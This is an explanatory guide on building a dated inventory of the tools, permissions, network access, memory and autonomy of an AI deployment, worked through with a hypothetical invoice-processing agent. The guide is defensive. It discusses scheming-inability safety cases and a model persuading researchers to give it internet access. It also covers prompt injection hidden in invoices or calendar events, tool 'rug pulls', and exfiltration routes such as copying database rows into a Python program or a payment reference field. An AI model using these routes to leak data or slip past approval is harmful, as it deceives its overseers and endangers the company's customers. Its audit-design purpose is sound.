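# Establishing what an AI deployment permits a model to do

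## What an affordance inventory is and when a risk claim needs one

An affordance inventory is a dated, versioned record of the tools, permissions, network access and memory that one deployment gives an AI model, and of how much the model may do without human involvement. A deployment is one model used in one setting, together with the software around it. Deployers and auditors need the inventory to judge a risk claim, which is a statement that a named harm is impossible or unlikely in a named deployment over a named period. The same model can answer homework questions in one deployment and prepare bank transfers in another, and testing the model by itself will not show the difference.

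Engineers often present an important risk claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The practice comes from fields such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers in those fields build to a precise specification, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it. This makes it harder to base a safety argument on the model's own properties and more tempting to base it on where the model is deployed.

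### Inability and lack of opportunity

One way to argue that a model will not cause some harm is to show that it lacks the skill. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an argument of this kind that Google DeepMind made for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and an awareness of its own situation to do severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both, based on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real misdeed.

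The alternative is to grant that the model may have the skill and to show that this deployment gives it no opportunity to use it. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies, offer sample wording for each argument. For inability, the claim is that the system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". For lack of opportunity, the claim is that the system is "capable of causing serious harm, but it is restricted from using those capabilities". They attach two conditions to the second claim, that nobody will modify the system so that it can use those capabilities and that nobody will steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Adding a tool can break the first condition, and tools are added far more often than weights are stolen.

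At its best, an argument from lack of opportunity is a plain deduction. In an example from the same paper, a system with no external network access cannot send sensitive data out. The conclusion is as reliable as its premise, which is a fact about cables, settings and passwords that somebody can check but can also change.

Inability arguments weaken for a different reason, namely that models improve. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case built on the same two conditions, stealth and situational awareness, and notes that its authors expect to remove the inability argument from any future version.

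That safety case also shows how heavily an inability argument can depend on the deployment. It supports its stealth condition by claiming that AI agents "subject to human-designed oversight" cannot do unacceptable harm without top human-level stealth. Without that oversight, a model would not need stealth, so the claim depends on who reviews the model's work and what they can see, as well as on the model's skill. A risk claim needs an inventory if any of its steps depends on something the deployment withholds or supervises. The only exception is a claim of inability under every possible use and modification, which few developers of capable models could defend.

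### The invoice agent

In a hypothetical deployment, a company uses an AI agent to handle suppliers' invoices. An agent here is a program that repeatedly calls a language model. The model itself only produces text. When that text contains a request to act, such as looking up an order number, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's next input and calls the model again, until the job is done.

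The invoice agent reads a shared mailbox that receives invoices and queries the accounting database to match each invoice with an order. To do calculations and handle awkward attachments, it writes short Python programs and runs them in a container, an isolated environment where a program can access only the files and network connections that the container's settings allow. Those settings may allow a great deal. The agent drafts payments through the bank's programming interface. It also keeps notes between sessions, so it can reuse what it learned earlier about a supplier's odd numbering. A clerk reviews each drafted payment and approves or rejects it.

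The agent's program gets into the mailbox, the database and the bank's interface by presenting credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that authorize whoever presents them to act. The bank's computer checks the token but generally cannot determine whether the agent, an employee or a thief sent it. Most of these programs also keep logs of what they did and when. A log is often the only evidence of what happened, and it contains only the events that a programmer chose to record.

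The risk claim for this deployment is that the invoice agent cannot pay anyone or send company data outside the company unless a clerk approves it first.

The claim can still be true even if the model is an excellent programmer with a thorough knowledge of payment fraud. If the bank accepts only drafts from the agent's credential, and the agent has no connection to the outside, the model has no route for using those abilities. Replacing it with a better model would not open a new route.

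Then an office manager adds an email tool so the agent can answer suppliers who ask when they will be paid. The model's weights are unchanged, and it would score the same on every capability test. But the agent can now email data from the accounting database to anyone, and the clerk, who reviews payments, will not see it. The part of the claim about company data is now false, though the part about payments still holds.

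### Capability, affordance and permission

A capability is something a model can do when it tries and has the means, whether or not a given deployment allows it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue roughly that a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". The quotation marks leave open whether models can try at all. They use "model" to mean only the mathematical function that turns a list of word fragments into scores for the next one. They treat prompts, content filters and the external programs that run a model's code as background conditions.

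Harding and Sharadin also draw on a distinction between generic and specific abilities. "Jian can hit a home run" describes a generic ability, while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" describes a specific one. If someone takes away Jian's bat, Jian keeps the generic ability but loses the specific one. Capability is generic in this way, but a risk claim is about something much closer to a specific ability: what this agent can do from this container, with these credentials, during these months.

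A system needs an affordance to turn a general ability into an act. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the system's surroundings through which it can affect the world. The idea is central to *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published in January 2024 by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI systems. The paper traces a causal chain backwards from a system's effects on the world. Those effects come from its behaviour, which depends on its capabilities, its propensities (its tendencies to do one thing rather than another), and the affordances that determine which capabilities it can exercise. Training, security and governance are further back in the chain.

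The framework separates three senses of "can":

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any imaginable set of affordances. A chatbot in cold storage, with no computer running it, is still absolutely capable of chatting.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing.
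- Reachable capabilities add whatever it could do with affordances it might obtain from where it stands. The paper's example is a model such as GPT-4 that fails at adding two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator.

With the office manager's email tool, leaking data went from being an absolute capability of the invoice agent to a contextual one. Reachable capabilities are harder to inventory, because a list of what the agent can use today describes its contextual capabilities, while a claim that it "cannot" do something for the next six months concerns its reachable ones.

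Sharkey and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. A dangerous system can reach the world only through a terminal where researchers talk to it. If it is capable enough, it may persuade them to give it an internet connection. This scenario may be unlikely for an invoice agent, but the same reasoning applies. If a risk claim relies on the model's lack of opportunity, growing capability can undermine it when the route to harm runs through a person who can be persuaded or a program with a flaw. The claim is much more secure when no such route exists.

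Four things determine a system's affordances in this framework: how widely people and other systems use it; what interfaces, tools and surrounding programs it has; whether its training involves acting on the world or only a fixed set of data; and what guardrails constrain it. The guardrails include a requirement to ask a human before going online, spending money, starting new copies of the system or running code. The framework also recommends auditing any proposed change to the affordances, and such an audit would have caught the email tool.

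A later Apollo Research paper, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), divides an AI system's surroundings differently, into deployment context, affordances and permissions. It treats these as extrinsic factors, and the system's capabilities and propensities as intrinsic ones. Deployment context is the use case together with the environment, so an army that used one model to transcribe old documents and another to pick targets would have two deployment contexts. The paper keeps Sharkey and colleagues' definition of affordances, and defines permissions as the authorisations to exercise capabilities through those affordances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* focuses on extrinsic factors because researchers do not agree on which capabilities, or what level of them, could lead to a serious loss of control over an AI system, and a deployer can restrict access without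 waiting for them to agree.

A system can have either access or authorisation without the other. In an example from the same paper, a system may have technical access to a social media site and read its posts but have no permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no way of reaching the site.

The two usages treat the clerk's approval differently. For Sharkey and colleagues, the approval is a guardrail, and guardrails help determine the affordances, so a company that stops requiring that approval has expanded what the agent can use. For Stix and colleagues, the affordance is the bank's interface, which is unchanged, and the company has widened a permission. The later usage is better for an inventory because it requires whoever fills it in to record both what the agent can reach and what it may do there, and a mismatch between the two is worth knowing about.

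Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, list four affordances and ten permissions for an imagined assistant that helps an intelligence agency mark the secrecy level of documents. Removing two permissions, to write proposed markings into the original notes and to summarise lines that carry no marking, blocks three harmful courses of action while leaving the correct one open and all four affordances in place. This assumes effective enforcement, which is a large assumption. The assistant keeps its access to the file systems and its permission to save edited documents, so some mechanism has to tell a forbidden edit from an allowed one. If the only obstacle is a sentence in the assistant's instructions, the assistant is still able to do what it is no longer permitted to do.

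### The five parts of an inventory

Stix and colleagues try out their scheme on an agent that manages a user's email, which is similar to the invoice agent. They start with four affordances (email, a calendar, the internet and the user's files) and four permissions (to read, send and delete messages and to download attachments). They first remove internet access and permission to delete, because the job does not require them. They then note that an agent with access to the files could attach any of them to a message, and suggest confining it to one folder or having the user approve each email before it is sent. They bring up memory only as a further remedy, suggesting that the agent could see the current thread instead of the whole inbox.

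This works well for thinking through a design, but the authors say it is not exhaustive. They leave out attacks in which someone hijacks the agent with instructions hidden in an incoming email, and a risk claim about an agent that reads strangers' invoices must account for those. Memory and human approval also matter too much to such a claim to be covered only incidentally. An inventory therefore gives them their own headings, alongside tools, permissions and network access.

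The tools part shows which actions the model can request by name, such as drafting a payment or running a Python program. The permissions part shows what each action can do, since the same bank interface might accept drafts under one credential and release money under another. Network access needs its own entry because a Python program inside the container can open any connection the network allows, even if the agent has no browsing tool. The memory part covers information that persists over time. For example, if the agent copies a sentence from a supplier's email into its notes on Monday, that sentence is part of the model's input on Friday. The autonomy part identifies the actions that a person sees before they take effect, which for the invoice agent are the payments but not the database queries or Python programs.

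Companies have no settled method for collecting this information. Apollo Research's *NIST RFI* (2026), a March 2026 comment to the American standards agency NIST, still recommended work to understand which affordances and permissions agents could receive in high-stakes settings. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues for pairing tests of the model with an analysis of hazards in the whole system, and for tracking whether the controls keep working. In the review by Lee and colleagues, at most a tenth of the studies tied their safety claims to monitoring of the system in operation. An inventory carries a date and a version number because a deployment can change quickly. An office manager, for example, might add an email tool in an afternoon.

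## Stating the claim and drawing the boundary of the deployment

An engineer who says "the agent cannot reach the internet" may mean that it has no browsing tool, that a firewall blocks its container, or that it was instructed to stay offline. Each meaning needs different evidence. The statement also doesn't specify which copy of the agent it describes, how long the restriction will hold, or whether looking up a web address counts as reaching the internet. Two careful reviewers could examine the same settings and disagree about whether the statement is true. Before anyone lists tools and permissions, somebody has to rewrite the statement so that evidence could settle it.

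### What makes a claim auditable

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) calls a claim auditable when its author has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, and a decision rule. Each record must be obtainable and have a named writer, because a reader's trust in it depends on who wrote it and who could change it. The author has to fix all four before anyone reaches a verdict. Otherwise, a company that finds an email that contradicts its claim can decide afterwards that the recipient did not count as external.

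The definition comes from professional auditing. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking organisations' statements, a practitioner asks before accepting the work whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is available. "Our agent is safe" fails this check. Rewriting a claim to pass usually narrows it. In the paper's example, "a person approves every external email" becomes a statement about emails with attachments, in one month, under one version of one policy.

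An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim. The claim is contradicted when the records establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action within its scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. A missing record alone does not contradict a claim, since a lost log may have contained a valid approval.

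Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method, and they invented the records in their example. They also leave out materiality, the auditor's judgement about which errors are large enough to matter, so any exception, however trivial, refutes a claim. This strictness suits a claim that something cannot happen, though it would be excessive for a claim about good performance.

### From what an agent did to what it can do

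The three verdicts apply to actions an agent has taken, but a risk claim is about actions it could take. Zhao and colleagues point out that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a run record, the log of a given run, shows what it did. Run records are therefore incomplete evidence for a risk claim. A single logged email shows that the agent was able to send email, but six months of logs without one do not show that it was unable to, because perhaps no invoice gave it a reason to send any.

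The method needs some adapting. The claim covers routes instead of actions. A route is any sequence of steps that uses the tools, credentials and connections available to the agent and ends in the harm. The records are mostly settings, such as the tool manifest (the list of tools offered to the model) and the scope of each credential (the actions and resources for which it is valid). They also include the results of probes, which are harmless test actions run from inside the deployment to show whether a route is open. The claim is contradicted if any route is open. It is supported if the list of routes is complete and every route on it is either closed or blocked until the required approval is given. It is undecidable if the records cannot establish either.

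The hard part is showing that the list of routes is complete. Suppose a reviewer confirms that the invoice agent cannot email anyone, browse the web or upload files. To conclude that the agent cannot send data out at all, she also needs to know that no other route exists. Here that conclusion would be false, because a payment draft has a free-text reference field that the payee will read. The agent could put customer names in that field, and a clerk who looks only at the payee and the amount would approve the draft.

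A deployment is easier to check if it is built to have few routes, because a reviewer who checks many routes one by one still has to argue that the list is complete. If one component blocks everything except a few permitted connections, the reviewer can check those connections and then check that nothing gets around the component. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft on how banks could describe their agents in a standard form, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) ask for something similar on platforms where many teams build agents. They want actions outside a stated set to be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". *AgentBound* (2025) introduces a system that controls what agents' tool servers may access, and it also denies access by default.

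Who compiles the inventory also matters. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) relies on a result from Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party under audit cannot show that it is complete. An inventory compiled only by the team that runs the agent has the same weakness.

### Choosing the boundary

A list can only be complete relative to a boundary. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends stating what is inside the boundary, what belongs to the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system can change while the claim is in force. Its example is RobotCorp, a fictional robotics firm with a coding agent. The boundary contains the model as RobotCorp has configured it, the surrounding software and permissions, and the controls that monitor its code. The environment includes the internet and the model as its developer supplied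 it. The safety case relies on both but provides no assurance about them.

Real safety cases can leave the boundary of the deployment unclear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and supporting software. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" covered only Google DeepMind or extended to Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

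RobotCorp's claim covers a named model version for three months. If the company moves from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6, the agent cannot merge code again until somebody revalidates it. A claim that a model lacks opportunity needs the same check wherever a more capable model might persuade a person or exploit a flaw. Hsu and colleagues also identify a deployment by its model version, along with its software, tools, credentials, environment, accountable owner and date.

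One set of files can also produce many running copies. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count each running instance as a separate agent with its own context. Two instances of the invoice agent may have different permissions if an administrator started one of them with an older, more powerful credential. Reid and colleagues also warn that when somebody shuts down an agent, any helpers it has started may keep running. A claim about "the agent" should cover every instance, including any that people have forgotten are running.

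Whether a test copy falls inside the boundary needs to be decided separately. Hsu and colleagues observe that an agent in an isolated test environment with read-only credentials poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials. A blocked probe in the test copy is therefore weak evidence that production would block it too. But a test copy that holds a working bank credential belongs inside the boundary, whatever the company calls it.

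Other agents can widen the boundary. If the invoice agent can pass work to a second agent, Hsu and colleagues would include whatever the second agent may do on its behalf. They describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it, so that together they do something none of them could do alone. The receiving agent may also assume that a request is authorised and use a permission that the requesting agent lacks, which Reid and colleagues call a "confused deputy" failure. If the company has a reporting agent that reads the invoice agent's notes and can send email, the invoice agent has a way to send information outside the company, even though nobody gave it an email tool.

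A supplier who sends invoices may also use an agent, and Reid and colleagues caution that this agent becomes part of the system even though the company doesn't control it. Since the company cannot inventory the supplier's software, it can put the boundary at the mailbox and assume that anything may arrive there.

Security practice offers two ways to treat services that other firms run. One follows NIST's definition of a *system boundary*, which includes every component that an official is to authorise and excludes connected systems that are authorised separately. This divides responsibility clearly, but a claim that the deployment doesn't permit an action can still be false because of what an excluded system allows. Even if the bank's systems have passed every inspection, the company still needs to know whether the bank will release money on the agent's credential alone.

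FedRAMP, the American programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, starts from the information at risk. Under FedRAMP's *minimum assessment standard*, a provider must include every resource likely to handle federal information or to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For each outside service that could affect customers' data, FedRAMP's *minimum assessment scope* (2026) requires the provider to record why it needs the service, how it uses and configures it, and what limits the damage. This approach works better for an agent because it leaves the bank's internal systems outside the boundary and includes the settings that govern this agent's credential.

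Reid and colleagues treat a company and the AI vendor that runs the model as jointly deploying one agent, so any tool or storage the vendor attaches to the model is also inside the deployment boundary.

Inherited permissions are the easiest to overlook because nobody decided to grant them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that in many agents built like OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, the model, its tools, its memory and its file access all share one trust domain, with no internal barrier between them. A tool meant for one folder may therefore be able to read a password file elsewhere on the machine. An agent inherits even more when it uses an employee's account. If the invoice agent runs under the office manager's login, it can open whatever she can open, and it gains access to more when she is promoted. Reid and colleagues advise against running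 agents on borrowed user credentials. *AgentBound*, by contrast, envisages agents whose permissions follow those of the employee who invokes them. In such a deployment, the boundary has to include the employee's account and any change to it.

### Boundaries that are too narrow or too wide

A claim can be true but useless if its boundary is too narrow. Somebody could draw the boundary around the container, show that no Python program inside can open a connection, and conclude that data cannot leave. This would leave out the agent's main program, which runs outside the container and holds the mailbox credential. RobotCorp met a similar problem when it tried to reuse Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini. That argument assumed Google's own oversight, but a customer acquires "the AI, not the oversight environment", as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety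 Decisions* puts it.

Drawing the boundary too widely creates extra work and can leave the claim with little content. FedRAMP excludes minor services whose compromise would pose negligible risk, to avoid unnecessary burden on providers, assessors and agencies. Hsu and colleagues describe a platform at the payments company Stripe that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, while teams keep creating and changing agents on it. They say a single profile for such a platform would be "too broad to bind anything". They suggest a separate claim that no agent on the platform can exceed a stated ceiling, which each agent's own claim can then rely on. One counterexample would disprove the ceiling claim and invalidate every claim that relies on it.

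For the invoice agent, a workable rule is to include anything that could make a payment, carry data out of the company, or change whether the agent can do either. This excludes the office printer unless it can send email, as many can.

### The invoice agent's claim, rewritten

The loose version of the claim was that the agent can neither pay anyone nor send company data outside the company without a clerk's prior approval. Taken literally, this was never true, because a payment draft containing a supplier's name and account number reaches the bank before the clerk approves it. The company also rents its model from an outside vendor, so every invoice the agent reads goes to the vendor's computers. Neither transfer is the kind of leak the company is trying to prevent, so the new version explicitly permits both.

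The phrase "company data" is also a problem, because deciding whether a message contains any takes judgement. Zhao and colleagues give "discloses no identifying information" as an example of a rule with the same difficulty, since its meaning cannot be settled from records alone. The new version avoids that judgement by covering everything the agent sends.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Payment and data rule, version 1. A clerk must approve each payment before the bank releases it, after seeing the payee, account number, amount and reference text. The agent may send data to the model vendor and, in payment drafts, to the bank. Anything else it sends outside the company needs a clerk's prior approval of the content and the recipient. |
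| Boundary | Every instance that holds a production credential; the named model version and anything the vendor attaches to it; the agent's program, container and host machine; its accounts and credentials, with the bank's settings for them; its notes; the approval step; any program or agent that acts on its output. |
| Routes and period | Every route to a payment or an outgoing transfer from inside the boundary, from 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027, or until someone changes the model, tools, permissions, network rules or approval step. |
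| Records and writers | Tool manifest (agent team); network and machine settings (IT department); account rights (database and mailbox administrators); credential scope and approval rules (bank); vendor settings (model vendor); probe results (a tester outside the agent team). |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if one route is open without the required approval. Supported if the records show that the list of routes is complete and that each is closed or requires that approval. Otherwise undecidable, with the missing record named. |
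| Not covered | Whether the clerk judges well; what the bank and the vendor do with the data; software flaws that nobody has yet reported. |

The last row matters as much as the others. The claim does not protect against a clerk being fooled, because a clerk who approves a forged invoice has not broken the rule. It also leaves out unknown flaws. That is a significant limitation, since *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* cites an incident at OpenAI as evidence that AI systems may break out of isolated environments. But no list of settings could rule out a flaw nobody knows about, so "cannot" here means that the deployment, as configured, contains no known route.

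Each part of the inventory now has specific questions to answer:

- For tools, can any of them, or any Python program the agent writes, make or alter a payment, or put text where an outsider will read it?
- For permissions, does the bank accept only drafts from the agent's credential, or also orders to release money? Can the agent reach a more powerful credential, or change the supplier records that the clerk checks against?
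- For network access, which addresses can the container connect to, and which can the agent's main program and the host machine connect to?
- For memory, who can read or write the agent's notes, and does anything copy them outside the company or act on them?
- For autonomy, which actions take effect before the clerk sees them, does the approval screen show all four payment details, and can a draft change after approval?

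If one of these questions cannot be answered from the listed records, and no open route already contradicts the claim, the verdict is undecidable and the company knows which record it has to get.

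## Listing the tools and what each one can do

The invoice agent may have more tools than its programmers meant to give it. From memory, they would probably list five, for reading mail, querying the accounts, running Python, drafting payments and keeping notes. But if they connected the agent to a ready-made mail package, the package might also include a tool for sending mail.

The inventory should start from the running system's tool manifest. A complete request from the agent's program to the model contains the name, description and inputs of each available tool, so the person compiling the inventory can log one. The log shows tools built into the program and tools from outside packages. It may not show tools that the model vendor adds on its own servers, so that person also needs the vendor's settings.

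Source code is a weaker basis for the list than the definitions a running server returns, because some projects generate their tool definitions while running. A reviewer who reads only the code of such a project may not find a complete list in it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes a small program that connected to 100 running tool servers and collected the definitions of 1,856 tools, though the study excluded projects that generate their definitions this way.

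### How tools reach the model

Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside programs. The current specification came out on 28 July 2026. MCP's main software kits together get nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools, and a client inside the agent's program requests a list of them from the server. Each entry in the list has a name, a description in ordinary language, a definition of the inputs and sometimes a few labels. A long list arrives in several pages, so an export that stops after the first page is incomplete. The agent's program then puts the entries into the model's input. When the model requests a tool, the client passes the request to the server, which runs the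 code and returns a result. The model chooses tools by their descriptions and doesn't see the code.

The list of tools can change while the agent is in use, and it can depend on who asks for it. The Model Context Protocol's draft page on tools allows a server to return different tools for different credentials, so an auditor who logs in as herself may see a different list from the agent's. Earlier versions also let the list vary between connections. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes that possibility, but some servers may still run an older version. It is therefore safest to export the list using the agent's own credential and connection.

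A server that supports change notices should send one when its list changes, but only to clients that have asked for them. The July version also gives each list a freshness period, during which a client can keep using a stored copy. An agent can therefore work from an outdated list for a while.

Neither feature helps if somebody changes the code behind a tool without updating its entry. *ETDI* (2025) calls the malicious version a "rug pull", in which a provider gets approval for a harmless tool and later changes what it does. When the paper came out, standard clients typically did not re-check a tool's full definition after approval.

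### Why a "read-only" label is only a hint

An MCP server can optionally label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or dealing with an "open world" of outside parties. These labels can help fill in an inventory, but the specification describes them as hints, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in a March post that a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. During the original review of the labels, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The compromise was to keep the labels as untrusted hints, which each client may weigh according to how much is known about the server. By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes and reach outside parties.

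A tool's label can be recorded in the inventory without further checks if it makes the tool look more dangerous, but it needs independent evidence if it makes the tool look safer.

A tool correctly labeled read-only can still leak data. Fetching a web page may change nothing on the server, but the web address can contain a customer's name, which whoever runs the server can read.

### Filling in a row for each tool

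Each tool gets a row, which needs the server's address and software version as well as the tool's name. The name alone can't identify the tool, because MCP specifies only that names should be unique within one server, and *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that 73% of 10,831 MCP servers have repeated tool names.

The inputs come from the exported definition. Free-text fields need particular attention because they can carry almost anything, as the invoice agent's payment reference can.

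A tool's effects are harder to establish. They include every change it makes and every place it sends data, and its description may omit some of them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare tools' descriptions with their code. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and found that 11.3% had no description. Of the 17,030 tools with descriptions, 1,907 (11.2%) had one that did not match the code. Mismatches appeared in 35% of the servers.

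Many of these mismatches would not weaken a risk claim. In the most common kind (35.4%), the tool did less than its description promised. But in about a quarter of the cases (roughly 470 tools), the description omitted a side effect, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, a tool described as a local file search also uploads the search terms.

The true rate may be higher. Shi and colleagues checked by hand 200 tools that their checker had passed and 200 that it had flagged, and found five missed mismatches and eight false alarms. If both error rates hold for the whole set, about 13% of the described tools don't match their code.

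Careless documentation probably explains most of this. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none, although the scanner could have missed disguised ones. Whatever the motive, whoever compiles the inventory has to establish each tool's effects by reading its code or testing it, and should note which method supports each entry.

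The row should state whether an effect can be undone, who can undo it, and until when. A clerk can delete a payment draft, but the company may not be able to recover the money once the bank has sent it. The company also can't take back data that an outsider has read.

The row also names the account the tool acts under, since that account limits what the tool can do.

Where a tool runs also matters. A server on the company's own machine may have access to that machine's files and network. If another firm runs the server, every input the agent sends to the tool leaves the company, even if the tool only converts currencies. The invoice agent would break the payment and data rule by using such a tool, unless a clerk approved each transfer first.

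### Fingerprinting the entry

Once the row is complete, whoever compiles the list computes a hash of the tool's entry. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. The hash should cover the name, description, inputs, labels and server address, with the fields in a fixed order so that reordering them doesn't register as a change. A program can later export the list again and compare the hashes in seconds.

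The company can't leave this to the public MCP registry, a catalogue where anyone can publish a server. Kraishan found that the registry doesn't store tool definitions or their earlier versions. The details it does store can change while a server's identifier stays the same. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed a description or destination in this way, and the registered address of 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of those moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

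A fingerprint of the entry doesn't cover the code behind it. If the company runs the server itself, it can also fingerprint the installed software and block automatic updates. If another firm runs the server, the company usually has to rely on repeated tests of what the tool does.

*ProbeID* (2026) runs this kind of test by replaying recorded calls over 77 days and comparing the answers. One setting of its automatic check caught only three of seven changes. Three of the four it missed involved tools with a single recorded test call, so a company should record several calls for each tool. The row also has to include where a tool runs, because this can affect the tool's answers. In the study, the answers from a tool that lists the folders it may open changed because of the machine running the test, although the server stayed the same.

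### Narrow and open-ended tools

A tool that drafts a payment from a payee, an account number, an amount and a reference is narrow. It does one thing, and a reviewer can read its code and list its effects without knowing which invoice the agent will handle.

A tool that runs Python takes a program as input. Depending on the environment it runs in, that program could add two numbers, delete a folder or contact another computer. A shell, which runs typed commands on a machine, is similarly open-ended. So is a browser, because each website it can reach offers its own actions.

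A tool's name does not establish what it can do. A tool called "calculate" might run whatever it receives as Python, which would give the model a full code interpreter while the manifest appears to show a calculator. A tool meant to be narrow can also give the model more power than intended if a flaw lets part of an input run as a command. Kraishan estimates that at least 0.18% of the scanned servers had such a flaw, after correcting for the scanner's many false alarms. Such flaws are rare, but they are a reason to check the code of any tool that handles strangers' text.

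A database tool can be narrow or broad. A tool that accepts only an order number and returns the matching order is narrow. If the tool instead accepts any query in SQL, the usual database language, the model can read every table that the tool's database account can read, and it can change records if the account has write permission. Some database products also let a query write files or contact other servers.

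No reviewer can list everything an open-ended tool might do, so its entry has to describe the limits around it. For Python running in a container, the entry lists the files and credentials inside the container, the network connections the code can open, the other programs it can call, and the account it runs under. An entry such as "used for calculations" describes only the intended use, which doesn't limit what the tool can do.

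Where the job allows it, replacing an open-ended tool with a few narrow ones makes the claim about what the model can do much easier to check. The narrow tools are less flexible, though, because the invoice agent's programmers can't write a separate tool in advance for every kind of attachment.

### How harmless tools combine

Suppose the invoice agent's Python tool runs in a container that can connect to the internet but holds no company data, while its database tool can read the customer list but can only return it to the model. Neither tool can leak company data on its own.

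A database query tool and a tool that runs Python in a container can together send customer names to an outside address, even if neither can do so alone. The model queries the customer list and receives the names as text. It then writes a Python program that contains the names and asks the second tool to run it, and the program sends them out. The container doesn't need access to the database, because the model has copied the names into the program. A reviewer who approved each tool separately would miss this route.

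The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, a supplier could trigger an attack by hiding an instruction in an invoice. The Model Context Protocol post on labels describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a calendar event. A calendar tool and a tool for running code were enough for the attack to work, and the post identifies the code tool as the crucial part. It concludes that risk is a property of the whole session, since users often combine tools from several servers.

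Checking every pair of tools soon becomes impractical. Five tools form 10 pairs, but 40 form 780, and a route can involve more than two tools. A reviewer can work faster by asking whether each tool gives the model private data, whether it brings in text from outsiders, and whether it can send data out. Because the model can copy text from any tool's result into another tool's input, the reviewer should assume that any source of private data and any tool that can send data out form a route unless something outside the model blocks it.

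A tool that can edit suppliers' account numbers and a tool that drafts payments could together send money to a fraudster. A clerk checking the draft against the altered record would find that they match and approve the payment.

### Other ways of documenting tools

General guidance may help a company choose the columns for its list of tools, though only the company can fill in the rows for its own deployment. One example is *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a 2025 account of tool use in agent systems from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which starts from the position that developers, deployers and users all have to manage agents' security and reliability risks.

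A software bill of materials is closer to an inventory. It lists a program's components, so a company can quickly find out whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI systems' bills of materials, which supplement those for ordinary software. CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) reports that the new elements cover models, datasets, software components, providers, licences and other dependencies, and that they are not mandatory.

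A bill of materials can supply the version numbers for an inventory, but a list of components does not establish what a deployment can do. Two copies of the invoice agent could have identical components but different bank credentials, so only one could release money.

Official guidance on documenting whole AI systems is still at an early stage. Zhao and colleagues point out that NIST's draft AI 300-1 covers only datasets and models and leaves systems "to future work". In September 2026, Zhao proposed to NIST that developers document versioned tool definitions together with the model. A reader could then check whether the deployed agent has the same tools as the documented one.

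*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates how well-engineered one released version of an agent is, and separately records the strength of the evidence for each rating, on a scale from documentation to independent testing. Recording the strength of evidence would also be useful for each field of an inventory, because it would let a reader distinguish an effect someone tested from one copied out of a description. The ratings themselves are less dependable, since only 11 of 22 agents kept the same level when the language models doing the rating were shown different evidence.

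### The invoice agent's tool rows

The rows below come from an imagined export of the invoice agent's manifest, with each tool's effects filled in from the code and settings where available.

| Tool and version | Inputs | Effects | Can it be undone? | Account and place | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail, 2.3 | Search terms, message number | Gives the model messages and attachments, including strangers' text | Nothing to undo | Shared mailbox account; agent's host machine | Narrow |
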